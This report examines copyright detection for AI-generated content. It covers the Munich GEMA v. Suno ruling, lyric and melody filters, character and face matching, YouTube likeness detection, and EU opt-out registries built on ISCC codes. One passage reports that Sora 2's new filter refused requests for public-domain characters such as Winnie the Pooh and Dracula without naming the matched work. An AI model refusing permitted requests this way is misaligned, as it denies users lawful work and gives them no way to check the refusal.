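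Suno argued that the complete lyrics had dictated the rhythm and the shape of the tune. Lyrics constrain a melody, since an eight-syllable line suggests eight notes. But even if a tune could only rise, fall or stay level between syllables, that line would allow 2,187 shapes, and a model with no memory of the song would be unlikely to repeatedly produce the right one. Suno also said its model could not store even 1% of its training data and asked why it would have stored these six songs. But Suno trained on millions of recordings, so well under 1% could still be thousands of songs, and GEMA had chosen hits, which tend to appear in training data many times.

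The court rejected part of GEMA's case, the claim that Suno made the songs available on demand, because a user who may need 176 attempts to get a song cannot get it whenever they like. But it also reasoned that, given Suno's 2.21 million visitors in October 2024, even one close copy per 176 requests would significantly affect the music market.

That figure isn't a measured rate, since GEMA said other attempts had infringed too, and it was looking for the clearest example, not the first. The rate would also apply only to people who type in the lyrics of a known song, a practice that Suno called abnormal and GEMA, citing online forum posts, called common. If 1% of the October visitors had each tried this once, a success rate of one in 176 would have produced about 126 close copies that month, and a rate of one in four about 5,500. Suno's logs could narrow this range.

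The 176 "Atemlos" requests took little effort and fit within Suno's $10 plan, which covers 500 songs a month. Lemley and Cooper suggested that a work probably isn't stored in a model in the legal sense if it takes thousands of attempts to reproduce, but "Atemlos" took far fewer.

### Filters in the Munich case

Suno told the court that it reliably blocks copyrighted lyrics, restricts artists' names and uploads, and takes down infringing tracks on request. GEMA replied that these safeguards were not in place when it sued. A working lyrics filter would have stopped all 338 requests, since each contained the original words. The requests described in the judgment didn't name any artists, so blocking artists' names would not have stopped them.

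A lyrics filter does not remove the melody from the model, however, so someone who typed new words with the same number of syllables might still get the old tune. Only a check on the finished track would detect this. GEMA also objected that filters do not remove the copies inside a model. The court treated those copies as infringing in themselves, as it had in the OpenAI lyrics case.

Output checks would have mattered more to Suno's defence under US law, which the Munich judges applied to the training. The judges distinguished the rulings in favour of Anthropic and Meta because no close copies had reached the public in those cases, whereas GEMA had found some made by Suno.

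Suno said the ruling misunderstood its technology and American law, and that it was considering an appeal, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany* (2026). The judgment, which was not final when the court issued it, concerns two older versions of Suno's model, and its order names six works. Complete Music Update (2026) interprets it as requiring Suno, in practice, to license GEMA's whole repertoire or stop using it, and describes the choice of only six songs as a tactic to keep the evidence manageable.

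Tracing the rights to even six famous songs took some work. All were in GEMA's database, but Suno disputed who could sue over them. GEMA had collected extra agreements from the composers or their representatives, including the daughter and former manager of Boney M.'s producer Frank Farian. It never signed one with Frank Mertens, who co-wrote "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young". Those appear to be the two songs for which GEMA sought an injunction but no damages. A registry that listed only GEMA as the owner would not have shown these differences between the songs.

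Only collecting societies can use the German rule that let GEMA challenge AI training done in the United States before a Munich court, as Reed Smith (2026) points out, so a songwriter suing alone could not rely on it.

### Copying, AI origin and influence

The Munich court asked whether Suno's tracks copied particular songs. People often confuse this question with two others, and each needs different evidence.

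| Question | Comparison | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the track copy a work? | The track against registered works | Reference files, melodies or lyrics |
| Did an AI make it? | The track against fingerprints of AI output, or a search for a watermark | Cooperation from the company that made it, or a detector |
| Which training works influenced it? | The track against the model and its training data | Access to both |

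Whether a track copies protected music is a separate question from whether AI made it, since a human cover band may copy a song and an AI track may copy nothing. Udio's registration of its tracks can show only that a track is AI-made, and only if it came from Udio. If a database treated those entries as proof of ownership, a Udio track that reproduced part of an older recording would give the same sound two owners. Google embeds an inaudible watermark, SynthID, in Lyria's tracks to identify them as AI-generated, and Gemini users can upload a file to check for it.

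Streaming services that want to stop people from using bots to play their own tracks need to find AI-generated music in bulk, whether or not it copies anyone's work. According to The Next Web, more than half of the new tracks that reach the streaming service Deezer are AI-generated, and up to 85% of streams of such music in 2025 were fraudulent.

Influence is the hardest to establish. A researcher could in principle retrain the model without one song and see whether the output changed, but testing millions of songs this way would take millions of training runs. Researchers therefore estimate the effect. For example, they can adjust a copy of the model to make it worse at producing the track in question, then check which training songs it has also become worse at predicting. Those songs probably contributed the most. To test such a method, researchers can retrain a small model without the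 songs the method identified and see whether it becomes less likely to produce the track.

A high influence score doesn't mean that a track copies anything. A generic twelve-bar blues might be slightly influenced by 10,000 recordings and infringe none of them. Influence estimates would be more useful for dividing licence money among the owners of training songs than for blocking outputs. They also depend on the developer's cooperation. Wieduwilt (2026) reports in *Suno's product chief details its AI safeguards* that Suno has fought in court to keep secret how many audio files it copied. GEMA didn't have this problem with its six songs because the court found that they were in the training data.

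### What the labels' licences change

Some of the record companies that sued the generators now license music to them. Warner settled with Suno in November 2025, and both Universal and Warner have settled with Udio. Universal and Sony were still suing Suno in July 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide. The contracts are private, so outsiders cannot see how strict a filter they require. But when Universal and Udio settled in October 2025, the two companies said Udio would add fingerprinting and filtering and keep users' creations inside its own service.

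If a fingerprint check misses a copy, a closed service limits the damage because the track cannot easily reach Spotify. Suno is partly closing its service. It plans to limit downloads so that people cannot distribute its songs in bulk, and to watermark and fingerprint its tracks so that distributors can spot misuse, according to Interspace Music's *Suno Publishes Principles for Responsible AI Music, New Anti-Fraud Tools*.

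A licence also complicates the filter. Before any deal, a generator could block every close match, but once Warner has agreed to some uses, the filter needs data on which songs the agreement covers and what it allows. Because ownership is divided, a generated track that borrows a melody could need Sony's permission even if Warner has given its own. To decide what to do with such a match, Suno would need share-by-share ownership records like the MLC's, linked to a melody matcher, which the MLC doesn't have.

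## Characters and faces in AI-generated images and video

A melody matcher can recognise a tune sung by a new singer because the notes stay in the same order, but a cartoon character has no such sequence. SpongeBob can stand on a beach, drive a lorry or appear as a clay figure, and copyright can protect him in each picture, although none repeats an earlier drawing. A perceptual hash would not connect these pictures because it records the pattern of light and dark in a single picture.

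Software that checks images for protected characters has to judge resemblance, usually in one of two ways. Engineers can train a classifier on many labelled pictures of SpongeBob to estimate the probability that a new picture shows him. Each extra character needs more training, so a classifier suits a list of fifty famous characters better than a registry that grows every day. They can also compare embeddings of the new picture and of reference pictures, so that adding a character takes only a few drawings. But an embedding also captures features that SpongeBob shares with other yellow cartoon figures, and copyright protects a distinctive character, not a type.

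*AMCR* (2025), a method for assessing copyright risk in image generators, reduces the decision to one rule:

infringement if similarity(generated image, reference image) > threshold

The rule assumes that an owner has spotted a suspicious picture and supplies the work to compare it with. A company screening its own outputs would first have to search every registered character for likely matches, and the search would miss characters whose owners never registered them. The threshold also substitutes for a court's judgement of "substantial similarity", which no single number captures well.

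### Sora 2 and the opt-out

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, at the end of September 2025. Only about a week earlier, it had started notifying talent agencies and studios that their material could appear unless they objected, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's new Sora video generator to require copyright holders to opt out* (2025). *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025) explains that owners had to ask OpenAI to block specific characters or flag particular videos, and could not object to everything at once.

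This opt-out arrangement favoured owners who had lawyers and advance notice. An illustrator with one character had less to list than a studio, but OpenAI did not write to her, and she might learn of the app only when somebody sent her a clip. When a registry starts empty and the company may use anything missing from it, owners who have not registered have in effect given permission.

The app soon filled with clips from *South Park*, *Rick and Morty* and *Dragon Ball Z*. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big film studios, replied that OpenAI, not copyright owners, was responsible for preventing infringement, according to Piracy Monitor's *Warned against uncontrolled infringement*. Later in October, CODA, a trade body for Japanese publishers and animation studios, told OpenAI that Japanese copyright law generally requires prior permission.

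Within days of the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised character owners controls closer to the opt-in system that Sora already used for real people. In a post reproduced by Cartoon Brew, he said owners would be able to specify how users could use their characters, "including not at all", and OpenAI would try sharing revenue with owners who allowed their characters to be used. He warned that some videos would still get past the controls.

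The new filter also blocked too much. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails* reports that about a week after launch, Sora was refusing requests for Steamboat Willie, Winnie the Pooh and Dracula, all characters in the public domain. These characters are hard for a matcher to handle because other versions of them may be protected. The American copyright in the 1928 film *Steamboat Willie* has expired, but Disney's later, similar-looking versions of Mickey Mouse remain protected. Dracula comes from an 1897 novel, but a particular film's Dracula may still have an owner. The reporter saw only a message that the content might be too similar to "third-party content". It did not identify the work or its owner, so the user, unlike a buyer of a domain name, could not check the match.

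In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora. The licence excluded actors' likenesses and voices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney Licenses Characters to OpenAI, Takes $1 Billion Stake* (2025). A user could therefore generate Woody from *Toy Story*, but not with the voice of the actor who plays him. To apply those terms, a filter has to recognise the character and the voice separately and look up a different owner for each.

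OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was discontinuing Sora, and the Disney deal ended with it. The app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the version that other developers could build on.

The remaining option is a general complaint form, OpenAI's *Copyright disputes* page. Complainants identify particular material, declare a good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law authorises it, and swear under penalty of perjury that they are acting for the owner. OpenAI may pass the owner's name, the complainant's email address and details of the report to whoever posted the material. The form is for reporting copies that somebody has already found, not for asking OpenAI to stop generating a character, which was the purpose of the Sora controls.

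### Four superheroes and a plumber's moustache

Researchers have tried using vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, to judge whether images copy protected characters. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) tested seven of them on 1,000 AI-generated pictures, 200 for each of five characters. Some pictures showed the character, while others resembled him without copying him because the researchers had told the image generator to steer away from him. Ten people who knew the characters judged the 50 hardest pictures, and their majority view became the label.

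Precision ranged from 0.37 to 0.82 and recall from 0.70 to 1, depending on the model, the character and whether the model first saw labelled examples. The high recall is less impressive than it looks. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught every copy of all five characters. The table compares its precision with the share of pictures that were copies, assuming the benchmark's "ratio" for each character means that share.

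| Character | Pictures that were copies | Precision without examples | Precision with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider-Man | 41% | 42% | 56% |
| Batman | 51% | 51% | 57% |
| Iron Man | 44% | 43% | 44% |
| Superman | 53% | 55% | 56% |
| Super Mario | 64% | 64% | 75% |

Without examples, Claude flagged almost every picture as a copy, so it caught nearly all the copies, but its precision was close to the share of copies among the pictures. It had apparently recognised a red cap and a moustache without checking further. Examples helped with Spider-Man and Mario but hardly at all with Iron Man or Superman.

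Some of the published figures are inconsistent. OpenAI's GPT-4o reportedly caught every Batman copy with a precision of 0.37, but a model that catches every copy can't have lower precision than it would get by flagging everything, and this figure is lower. The models tested are about two years old and far behind current ones. The benchmark still shows why tests need lookalikes, because the same models would have seemed nearly perfect without them.

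The human labels are also limited, because the ten people decided only whether a picture resembled the character, which is easier than deciding whether it infringed anything. *CopyJudge* (2025) tries to get closer to the legal question by imitating a test that American courts use. Its models break two pictures into elements such as composition and colour, discard whatever copyright does not protect, and compare the rest. With a flying hero, that should mean ignoring the cape and muscles, which many heroes have, and comparing the emblem and costume. The models are shown pairs of pictures that people have scored, so that their own scores match human ones more closely. The final score is then compared with a threshold to decide whether the picture infringes.

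Newer work suggests that the borderline cases remain difficult. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* used GPT-5-nano to score literary similarity under EU law. The model agreed closely with the researchers' labels on test cases written to be clear examples, and most of its errors were between neighbouring grades. Its scores for character similarity and pastiche varied more. Human experts also disagree about these, particularly about when a character is distinctive enough to protect, so there may be no settled answer to train a filter on. The researchers wrote the test cases themselves instead of taking them from real disputes, so the results do not show that the model would agree with a court.

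### Enrolling a face

A face, like a character, can be recognised in new pictures, but its owner is easier to identify. The difficulty is proving that the person asking for protection is the person in the picture. Without proof, a stalker could register someone else's face and receive a list of videos of that person.

YouTube built its likeness detection with the talent agency CAA to find AI-made or altered videos of real people. YouTube says that to enrol, an adult who owns or manages a channel must agree to biometric processing, then submit a government identity document and a short selfie video. This verification is stricter than the check that let MediaMuv claim 50,000 songs, and it can take five days.

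YouTube uses the selfie and the creator's own uploads to compute a template, a list of numbers that represents the creator's face. It then scans each new upload once, converts the faces it finds in the same way and looks for close matches. It does not scan older videos. The software has to process everyone on screen, including children, to find enrolled people. YouTube says it immediately discards the data on people who have not enrolled.

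An enrolled person sees possible fakes in a private queue. She can request removal on privacy grounds, make a copyright request if the video reuses her own footage, or leave the video up. YouTube's staff decide on privacy requests. The video must show a realistic altered or synthetic version of the person, so a crude caricature would not qualify.

Since August 2026 a match can also lead to a likeness claim, which can block a video completely. Rijo (2026) notes in *Likeness detection* that these claims do not cause strikes, and that labelling a video as AI-made doesn't protect the uploader. Unlike Content ID, the system doesn't let claimants leave a video online and collect its advertising money, so nobody can profit from a false claim as MediaMuv did. Someone could still use a false claim to block a critic's video.

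Detection tools are extending from faces to voices. According to *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026), YouTube began rolling out a tool on 4 December 2026 that looks for AI imitations of an artist's singing. The artist can ask for removal or leave the track up. Daddy Yankee, one of the artists whose music MediaMuv claimed, endorsed the tool.

### Real footage, parody and lookalikes

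*YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) lists four grounds for disputing a likeness claim. Each corresponds to a different way a match can be misleading.

| Ground | Example | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claimed person does not appear | An actor's lookalike advertises a garage | The software matched the wrong face |
| The content is not altered or AI-made | A news report shows a senator's actual speech | The face is right, but the video is genuine |
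| Parody, satire or public interest | A comedian makes a fake minister sing about potholes | The face and the forgery are right, but the use may be acceptable |
| Explicit consent | A presenter licensed her digital double to a training company | The permission is not in the video |

Better face recognition would help only with the first. The second needs a separate test of whether the video is synthetic, and YouTube says its tool may list genuine clips of enrolled people. Current AI models are getting good at that test, at least for still pictures. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared 19 models with people on 198 images, a third of them real photographs and the rest AI versions of the same faces. The best models beat the people, but some models leaned much further than any person towards calling everything real or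 everything fake. The models' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right, and a platform that automatically blocked videos whenever a model was "95% sure" would be relying on that confidence.

A person has to judge the third ground, parody and satire. YouTube promises in *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* to preserve parody and satire, even of world leaders, and adds that detection does not guarantee removal. Its August announcement on disputes gave no deadline for reviewing them, so a satirist could win a dispute only after an election, when most of the audience is gone.

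As more people enrol, lookalikes also become more common, just as a longer hash list produces more false matches. YouTube could tighten the threshold, but it would then miss more fakes in which the face is blurred or seen from the side. Checking for signs of AI would remove many wrong matches, but a system that works well for film stars may not work as well when everyone can join.

### From film stars to anyone with a channel

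YouTube's likeness detection began with well-known people, and the first creators named as testers, in April 2025, included MrBeast and Marques Brownlee. Members of YouTube's revenue-sharing programme got access that October. A pilot group of officials, candidates and journalists followed in March 2026, then talent agencies and their clients in April. Since May, any adult creator has been able to enrol in countries where the tool is available. By contrast, Content ID has fewer approved partners than it had in 2022.

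Opening the tool was easier partly because it gives its users less power. It finds videos and lets people complain about them, and a face has one obvious claimant, whereas a song may have several. People without a channel, and everyone under 18, still have to find fakes themselves and file an ordinary privacy complaint. Celebrities can have an agency or assistant review the videos it finds, while a teacher with a small channel has to do it in their own time.

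By April 2026, the number of removals through YouTube's likeness detection tool was "very small", according to eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* (2026). Perhaps there were few harmful fakes, or people chose to leave them up, or the tool missed them. The number of removals alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Counts of requests, refusals, and fakes that the tool missed but people reported would be more useful.

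TikTok is testing its own likeness detection tool (Priyadarshini, 2026, *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool*). If each platform runs a separate system, people who want protection everywhere will have to give each one their face and identity documents. A shared register would spare them that, but it would be a tempting target for thieves, and people can't change a stolen face the way they can change a leaked password. YouTube keeps the selfie video, legal name and face template for up to three years after a user last signs in.

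### Laws on digital replicas

The United States has no general federal right in a person's likeness. The NO FAKES Act, which YouTube supports, would create one covering digital replicas of anyone's face or voice. Rijo still described it as a bill in November 2026. Platforms would have to act quickly on removal requests, according to Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025). The text introduced in April 2025 would also require many services to use a digital fingerprint of the removed item to find other copies.

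That fingerprint rule resembles a shared hash list more than YouTube's likeness detection. It would catch reposts of one fake video but not a new fake of the same person. The bill exempts news, documentary and parody, but fingerprint matching can't distinguish these uses. A news programme that showed a fake to debunk it could match the fake's fingerprint.

A narrower federal law, the Take It Down Act of 2025, requires platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Some states go further in protecting likeness. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, for instance, protects a person's voice against unauthorised imitation.

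Denmark's government proposed in 2025 to add protection against realistic digital imitations to its copyright law. The right would cover ordinary people as well as performers, last until 50 years after death, and allow parody and satire. It would rely on notices from the people affected and would not require fingerprinting, so a Dane without a YouTube channel would still have to find a fake before reporting it. The government's target start date was 31 March 2026, but anyone relying on the right would need to check whether parliament has adopted it.

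## Registers of works and opt-outs built for AI

Authors in the European Union can object before a company trains a model on their work. The AI Act treats the EU's exception for text and data mining as covering AI training. Rightsholders can opt out of this exception, as GEMA did. They can do so in a machine-readable form, for instance, and companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU must have a policy for finding and respecting opt-outs.

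Opt-outs rarely stay attached to the works they cover. Richly and Posth explain in *TDM:AI* that a website's robots.txt file, which tells web crawlers which pages to avoid, has no effect on copies posted elsewhere. A photographer can embed an opt-out in an image file, but many social networks remove such data. *Technical TDM Opt Out Solutions*, by the German technology association Bitkom, assessed seven opt-out tools and found that none had achieved significant adoption. The EU is therefore considering a registry that would store opt-outs separately from the works and identify the works by their content.

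### The EU feasibility study

The European Commission's digital department commissioned a study of the idea in 2025. Its tender notice, *Study to assess the feasibility of a central registry* (2025), names Capgemini España and Visionary Analytics as the winning bidders and estimates the study's value at €300,000. The department asked them to consider both a central registry and a federated one, in which separate databases work together.

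The study combined desk research with interviews, a survey and a workshop, and the Commission published it in July 2026. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*, the study found that existing opt-outs are fragmented and sometimes contradictory, and concluded that a registry based on fingerprints could help. The registry would not store the works, run a licensing marketplace or decide who owns what.

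Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* describes how a registry of opt-outs would work. A photographer's software would compute a code from each picture, create a record and attach the opt-out. An AI developer would compute codes for the files it had collected, look them up, and leave out those with an opt-out. The photographer could later change her choice by updating one record, and the change would apply to every copy of the picture on the web. The update could not remove the picture from a model already trained on it.

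McCarthy (2026) reports in *Reflecting on the CommonsDB Final Conference* that the recommended design is a hybrid, in which the EU's intellectual property office (EUIPO) would run a central service to answer queries and collecting societies or national bodies would handle registration. An AI developer could then send queries to one place, and a composer could register through an organisation that already has her catalogue on file.

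The study includes indicative cost scenarios. In *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry*, STM, an association of science publishers, objects that the registry would be expensive to build and maintain and would not settle whether AI companies obey the opt-outs. Computing the codes would probably cost less than the staff needed to register millions of owners and handle their disputes. At a tenth of a second per picture, a billion pictures would need about 28,000 hours of processor time, a small fraction of what training a large model takes.

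Britain considered a similar "do not train" registry in 2024. Respondents to its consultation warned that opting out would be a heavy burden for individuals and small businesses, and the government has shelved its plan for an opt-out system.

### What EU bodies have done since

*EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* (Preiss, 2026) reports that the study called for a pilot before any wider rollout. In September 2026 the Commission announced plans to run one with the EUIPO. It also held a consultation on copyright and technology from 29 September to 3 November. In response, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) proposed a technical standard and an EU registry for opt-outs.

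In May, the EUIPO published a study proposing its own layer, CopyrightView, which would connect Europe's existing rights databases and leave each provider in charge of its own records. The two proposals overlap, and Keller and Posth (2026), in *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem*, complain that neither study settled how the registries should be governed. They want the EUIPO to set standards, certify independent registries and combine their records. Posth founded Liccium, a company that develops such registries, so he has an interest in how they are governed.

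The Commission is separately trying to agree a list of opt-out signals that AI companies should follow. De Champris (2026), writing in *Copyright & AI* for a technology-industry project, reports that participants disagreed at the first workshop in June and that the Commission delayed the second. De Champris also argues that data embedded in files is easily stripped and cannot reliably show who owns a work. A registry based on fingerprints would deal with the stripping problem but not the ownership problem.

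### From a text to a content code

The registry would rely on the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), an open standard that the standards body ISO adopted in 2024. Software computes the code, which has several parts, from the file.

| Part | What it is computed from | What a match suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-code | The title and other descriptions, if there are any | Two items have similar descriptions |
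| Semantic-code | The meaning of the content | Two items are about similar things |
| Content-code | The text, picture or sound itself | One item is a near copy of the other, perhaps in another format |
| Data-code | The file's raw data | The files are largely the same |
| Instance-code | The exact file | Nobody has changed the file |

The content-code does most of the work for opt-outs. For a text, the steps are roughly as follows:

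1. The software removes spaces, punctuation and capital letters, then cuts what remains into overlapping runs of 13 characters.
2. It converts every run into a number in 64 different ways, and for each way keeps only the smallest number.
3. It takes the last binary digit of each of the 64 smallest numbers, which gives a code of 64 digits.

Two texts that share most of their runs will usually share most of these smallest numbers as well. Let J be the runs that both texts contain as a share of all the different runs in either. Each smallest number then agrees with probability J. Where it does not agree, the last digits still agree half the time by luck, so on average:

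digits that differ = 32 × (1 − J)

| Text compared with a registered 100,000-word novel | J | Digits that differ, on average |
|---|---|---|
| The same text in another file format | 1 | 0 |
| A copy with one word in every hundred replaced | 0.93 | 2 |
| A copy with half of the text replaced | 0.33 | 21 |
| A 500-word passage copied exactly | 0.005 | 31.8 |
| An unrelated text | 0 | 32 |

A developer would look for registered codes that differ from its own in only a few digits. The software processes pictures in different steps, much like those of PDQ, Meta's perceptual hash, but compares the codes in the same way.

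A publisher gets an ISBN from an agency and assigns it to one edition, so the hardback, paperback and e-book of a novel each have their own. Nobody can work out an ISBN from the text, whereas anyone with the file can compute its ISCC. *CommonsDB, ISCC, Spaghetti, and Meatballs*, by an engineer at Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web, points out that rights databases could therefore use the ISCC as a shared key without first agreeing on who issues the numbers.

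According to the study, the code identifies a work wherever someone shares it. This is true of copies, but a novel and its French translation have different content-codes, as do a studio recording and a live version of the same song. The semantic-code may connect some of these versions, but it has the weaknesses of embeddings. The code also doesn't show who owns a work. Murphy Rider, who claimed the music in Murphy Campbell's videos, could have computed valid codes for Campbell's recordings.

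### Liccium and CommonsDB

Liccium has built an opt-out system, TDM:AI, on the ISCC. Creators publish a work's code and opt-out together in a public registry, and can add licensing terms. Posth and Richly, a lawyer who advises the project, also suggest that AI companies could publish the codes of their training files, which they say would be transparent without revealing trade secrets.

That would help rightsholders prove copying, but companies may worry about it more than Posth does. Anyone with a copy of a song could compute its code and check whether a company had used it. Suno has fought in court to keep even the number of its training files secret.

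CommonsDB, a pilot partly funded by the EU, records public domain and openly licensed works, which people are free to use. It aims to increase legal certainty for these works, according to Open Future's *CommonsDB Feasibility Study (Part 1)* (2025). Open Future, a policy organisation, led the project, and its partners included Liccium. The project aimed for five million works and had passed 6.6 million declarations by October 2026. Five suppliers, including the Rijksmuseum and Wikimedia's Swedish branch, provided all of the first 6.5 million. The total therefore shows that such a registry can run at that size, but it reveals little about whether individual artists would use it.

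Each declaration carries a digital signature and a time stamp, backed by certificates under the EU's rules on electronic identity. Someone who registered a false entry would therefore leave their name on it, unlike the uploader who hid behind the name "Murphy Rider". The signature proves who made the declaration, but the declaration's accuracy depends on what the museum knows about the picture.

McCarthy traces the idea for CommonsDB to a 2021 white paper on upload filters. The registry suits output screening better than an opt-out list does, because a filter that flagged an AI picture for resembling a painting could check whether the painting is in the public domain. Free classical recordings drew many wrong claims in the Content ID audit, and a list of them would have given YouTube a reason to doubt those claims. A company can also keep a copy of the whole registry on a machine as small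 as a Mac mini, so it could check outputs without sending them to anyone.

### SoundExchange's registry

SoundExchange, which collects royalties for recordings in the United States, announced a similar registry for music. RouteNote's *SoundExchange is planning an AI music registry to protect rightsholders* reports that rightsholders would state whether AI companies may train on their recordings, and that SoundExchange would build the registry on its existing database of ISRCs. Taking part would be voluntary, and staying out would not weaken anyone's rights. RouteNote gives no launch date, and it is unclear whether the registry has opened or how many recordings it covers.

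Because SoundExchange starts from ISRCs, its registry begins with a large catalogue, whereas the EU registry would start almost empty. But a developer that finds an unlabelled music file on the web has to identify the recording before it can look up the ISRC, so it would need a fingerprint service as well. SoundExchange's registry also covers only recordings, so a songwriter who objected to training would have to rely on the recording's owner to register the objection.

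### Looking up outputs instead of training files

These opt-out registries are meant for material that goes into a model. An AI company could also check its outputs against them, and some of those lookups would work. For example, if a model reproduced a registered photograph almost exactly, the content codes would match.

Most copying in AI output is partial, however. Open Future's *Copyright Infrastructure* describes an article by Gary Marcus and Reid Southen, who showed that image generators produced pictures closely resembling frames of popular films in response to generic requests. A film's content-code summarises the whole film, so even a perfect copy of one frame would not match it. Similarly, the code for the 500 words copied from a novel is almost as far from the novel's code as the code for an unrelated text.

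Storing a code for each passage, rather than one for each book, would produce more false matches. Suppose the software accepts codes that differ in up to eight of their 64 bits, and that the codes of unrelated texts are effectively random. A registry of 6.6 million books, with one code each, would wrongly match about one query in 550. If it divided every book into 200 passages, it would hold 1.3 billion codes and wrongly match about three queries in ten. Longer codes, which the standard allows, would remove nearly all of these false matches. They would not help detect a quotation that begins halfway through one passage and ends halfway through the next, because it shares too little with either. An index of word sequences, like those in the text filters, handles quotations better.

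The larger problem is that the registry shows whether a rightsholder has opted out of training, which has little to do with whether an output infringes.

| Registry entry | May a company train on the work in the EU? | May it give users a close copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out recorded | Only with permission | Only with permission or under an exception such as quotation |
| No opt-out recorded | Usually, unless the owner has opted out some other way | Only with permission or under an exception such as quotation |

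A writer's choice about AI training does not settle whether a particular output is allowed. A novelist who has no objection to training has not agreed to let a chatbot reproduce her book, and one who has opted out cannot object to every story that resembles hers. A yes or no is enough for training, because the developer already has the file and only needs to know whether to use it. Checking an output requires someone to judge how similar it is to the earlier work, which parts of that work are protected and what the use is for.

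The European Commission is handling outputs separately. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), it promised a study of how technology can help prevent, detect and remove infringing AI-generated content without affecting lawful uses. The results are meant to inform the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI companies, whose signatories commit to reducing the risk of infringing outputs.

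### Seven million files and 482,460 works

Nobody yet knows what share of protected works an opt-out registry would cover. Anthropic's settlement with book authors gives an idea of how many could be left out. In September 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion over its library of more than seven million pirated copies, or roughly $3,100 per work that qualified for payment, before legal fees and other costs. The final list of qualifying works had 482,460 entries, about one for every 14 or 15 files.

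Many of the missing files were duplicates. If the library held an average of two copies of each book, it contained about 3.5 million different works, and the list covered 14% of them. With an average of four copies, the list covered 28%. These averages are hypothetical, but the list would have covered most of the works only if the average were more than seven copies.

To be on the list, a book needed an ISBN or the equivalent Amazon number. Its owner also had to have registered it with the U.S. Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. These conditions follow American law, under which an owner who registers late usually cannot claim the fixed damages that made the lawsuit so expensive for Anthropic. A book can be protected by copyright without meeting them. For example, a British novelist whose publisher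 never registered her book in the United States still owned the copyright, but her book was not on the list.

Authors could search the list on a public website by title, name or ISBN. The owner of a listed book could claim a payment, leave the settlement and keep the right to sue, or object to the terms in court. There was also a procedure for authors and publishers who disagreed about how to divide a payment. A writer whose book was missing could check the Copyright Office's public records to see whether someone had registered it in time. If nobody had, she received nothing but kept her claims, since the settlement covered only the listed works.

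The EU could not copy those conditions. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, forbids countries to make foreign authors' protection depend on registration, and the Commission says that its registry must not circumvent that rule. An EU registry would still depend on someone entering each work. The lawyers who drew up the Anthropic list had copies of the pirate libraries' catalogues, a government register to compare them with and $1.5 billion to distribute. The organisers of an opt-out registry would have to persuade millions of authors to register their works without paying them.

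## Designing a shared lookup service for AI outputs

An opt-out registry helps a developer decide whether to train on a work. After a model produces a paragraph or a song, its operator needs to know whether the output copies something, who claims the original, and what to do about it. Audible Magic sells part of this for music. A service shared by several AI companies and covering several kinds of work could borrow most of the rest from the older registries.

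### One novel, from registration to appeal

Suppose a novelist called Ruth registers a book of 100,000 words. She proves her identity, uploads the text and states which rights she holds, in which countries and until when. The service searches for earlier copies under other names. If it finds one, it marks Ruth's entry as unconfirmed until she supplies some evidence. Until then, AI companies don't block outputs or pay anyone because of her entry.

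The service then computes codes from the text and adds them to its index. A novel needs overlapping runs of words, a recording needs an audio fingerprint, and a cartoon character needs embeddings. The single service would therefore consist of several indexes with very different error rates.

An AI company queries the index while its chatbot is writing. Chatbots display words as they produce them, so the company has to hold back a short stretch of text to check it. If the model writes 50 words a second and the matcher needs 40 words, the user waits an extra 0.8 seconds for the first words, plus the lookup time. After that, the text appears at its normal speed.

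If there is a match, the service returns the entry, the matching words, the claimed owner and whether anyone has confirmed the claim. It can't determine whether the output infringes, because it has no information about licences or the purpose of the output. The AI company records the match and decides what the user sees.

People need to be able to appeal to both the AI company and the registry. A student who was refused a lawful quotation would appeal to the company, while a poet who says that Ruth's book reprints his verses would appeal to the registry. If the poet is right, the service should correct the entry for every company at once, which GIFCT's database does not do.

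Filling the index would probably take longer than building it. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes copyright databases as incomplete, constantly changing and fragmented across jurisdictions. Reusing even existing collections, such as the articles publishers supply to Turnitin for checking manuscripts, would require new permissions.

### Three places to do the matching

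In a central design, AI companies send their outputs to one operator, which does the matching. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright Office as Pivot Between Copyright Holders and AI-Service Providers* goes further and proposes that AI companies give a copyright office access to everything their models generate. The office would use this archive to check whether people created the works they register. But the archive would also contain private material such as medical questions, business plans and draft resignation letters.

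Sending hashes instead of text protects users less than it seems to. Suppose a company sends a hash of every five-word run in an answer. Someone who guesses the first four words can combine them with each of 50,000 possible fifth words, hash each combination, and see which result is on the list. That reveals the fifth word, and words two to five can then be used to find the sixth. Recovering a 500-word answer this way takes about 25 million guesses, which one computer can make in seconds.

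In a second design, each AI company keeps a copy of the index and does its own matching, so it doesn't have to send outputs elsewhere for checking. The lookup needs no network trip and can be as fast as GitHub's search for matching code. Storage is also manageable, since at the Bloom filter sizes given earlier, an index of ten million novels would take up about 1.25 terabytes.

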